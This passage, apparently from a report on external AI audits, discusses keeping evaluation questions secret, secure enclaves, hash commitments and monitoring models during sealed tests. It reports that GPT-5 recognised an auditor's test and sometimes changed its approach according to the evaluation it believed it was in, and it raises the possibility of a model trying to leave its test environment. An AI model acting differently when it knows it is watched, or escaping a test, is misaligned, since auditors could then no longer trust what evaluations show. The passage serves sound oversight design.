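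A developer that has seen the questions or scoring rules may, even unintentionally, train its next model to do well on them rather than to be safe. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this kind of concern is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI test. The questions had to pass through OpenAI's own systems, so the fully private set was not used.

GPT-5 showed that a model can become familiar with an auditor's tests. In one run, it correctly identified its task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, though in others it misidentified the test or the organisation. OpenAI's system card reports that the model sometimes changed its approach according to the kind of evaluation it thought it was in.

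Identity checks are also more reliable when the auditor conducts them secretly. Guo and colleagues assume that the service can't distinguish the auditor's requests from other customers'. The auditor should therefore write new questions for each comparison and make them resemble ordinary use.

Trusted hardware could protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions, because they would be processed inside a secure enclave that neither party can read. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, include these enclaves among the safeguards they recommend for remote evaluations. At the time, they considered on-site evaluation preferable but unfeasible. METR's staff have since begun working inside Anthropic. This arrangement protects the weights well but leaves the auditor's questions on the developer's equipment.

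Developers have a serious objection to tests they can't watch. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and a fully sealed test could make such an accident even harder to notice. Ashdown should be able to see which computers the model contacts, how much processing it uses and whether it tries to leave the test environment. For most tests, Ashdown can monitor these without reading the questions.

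A developer who can't see the questions may reasonably worry that the auditor will change them, or the pass mark, after seeing the results. Hashes can help here too. Before testing, the auditor can write its questions and scoring rules in a file, add a long random string so that nobody can use the hash to check guesses about the contents, and give Ashdown the file's hash. If Ashdown disputes the finding, both sides can let a trusted third party see the file and confirm that it matches the hash.
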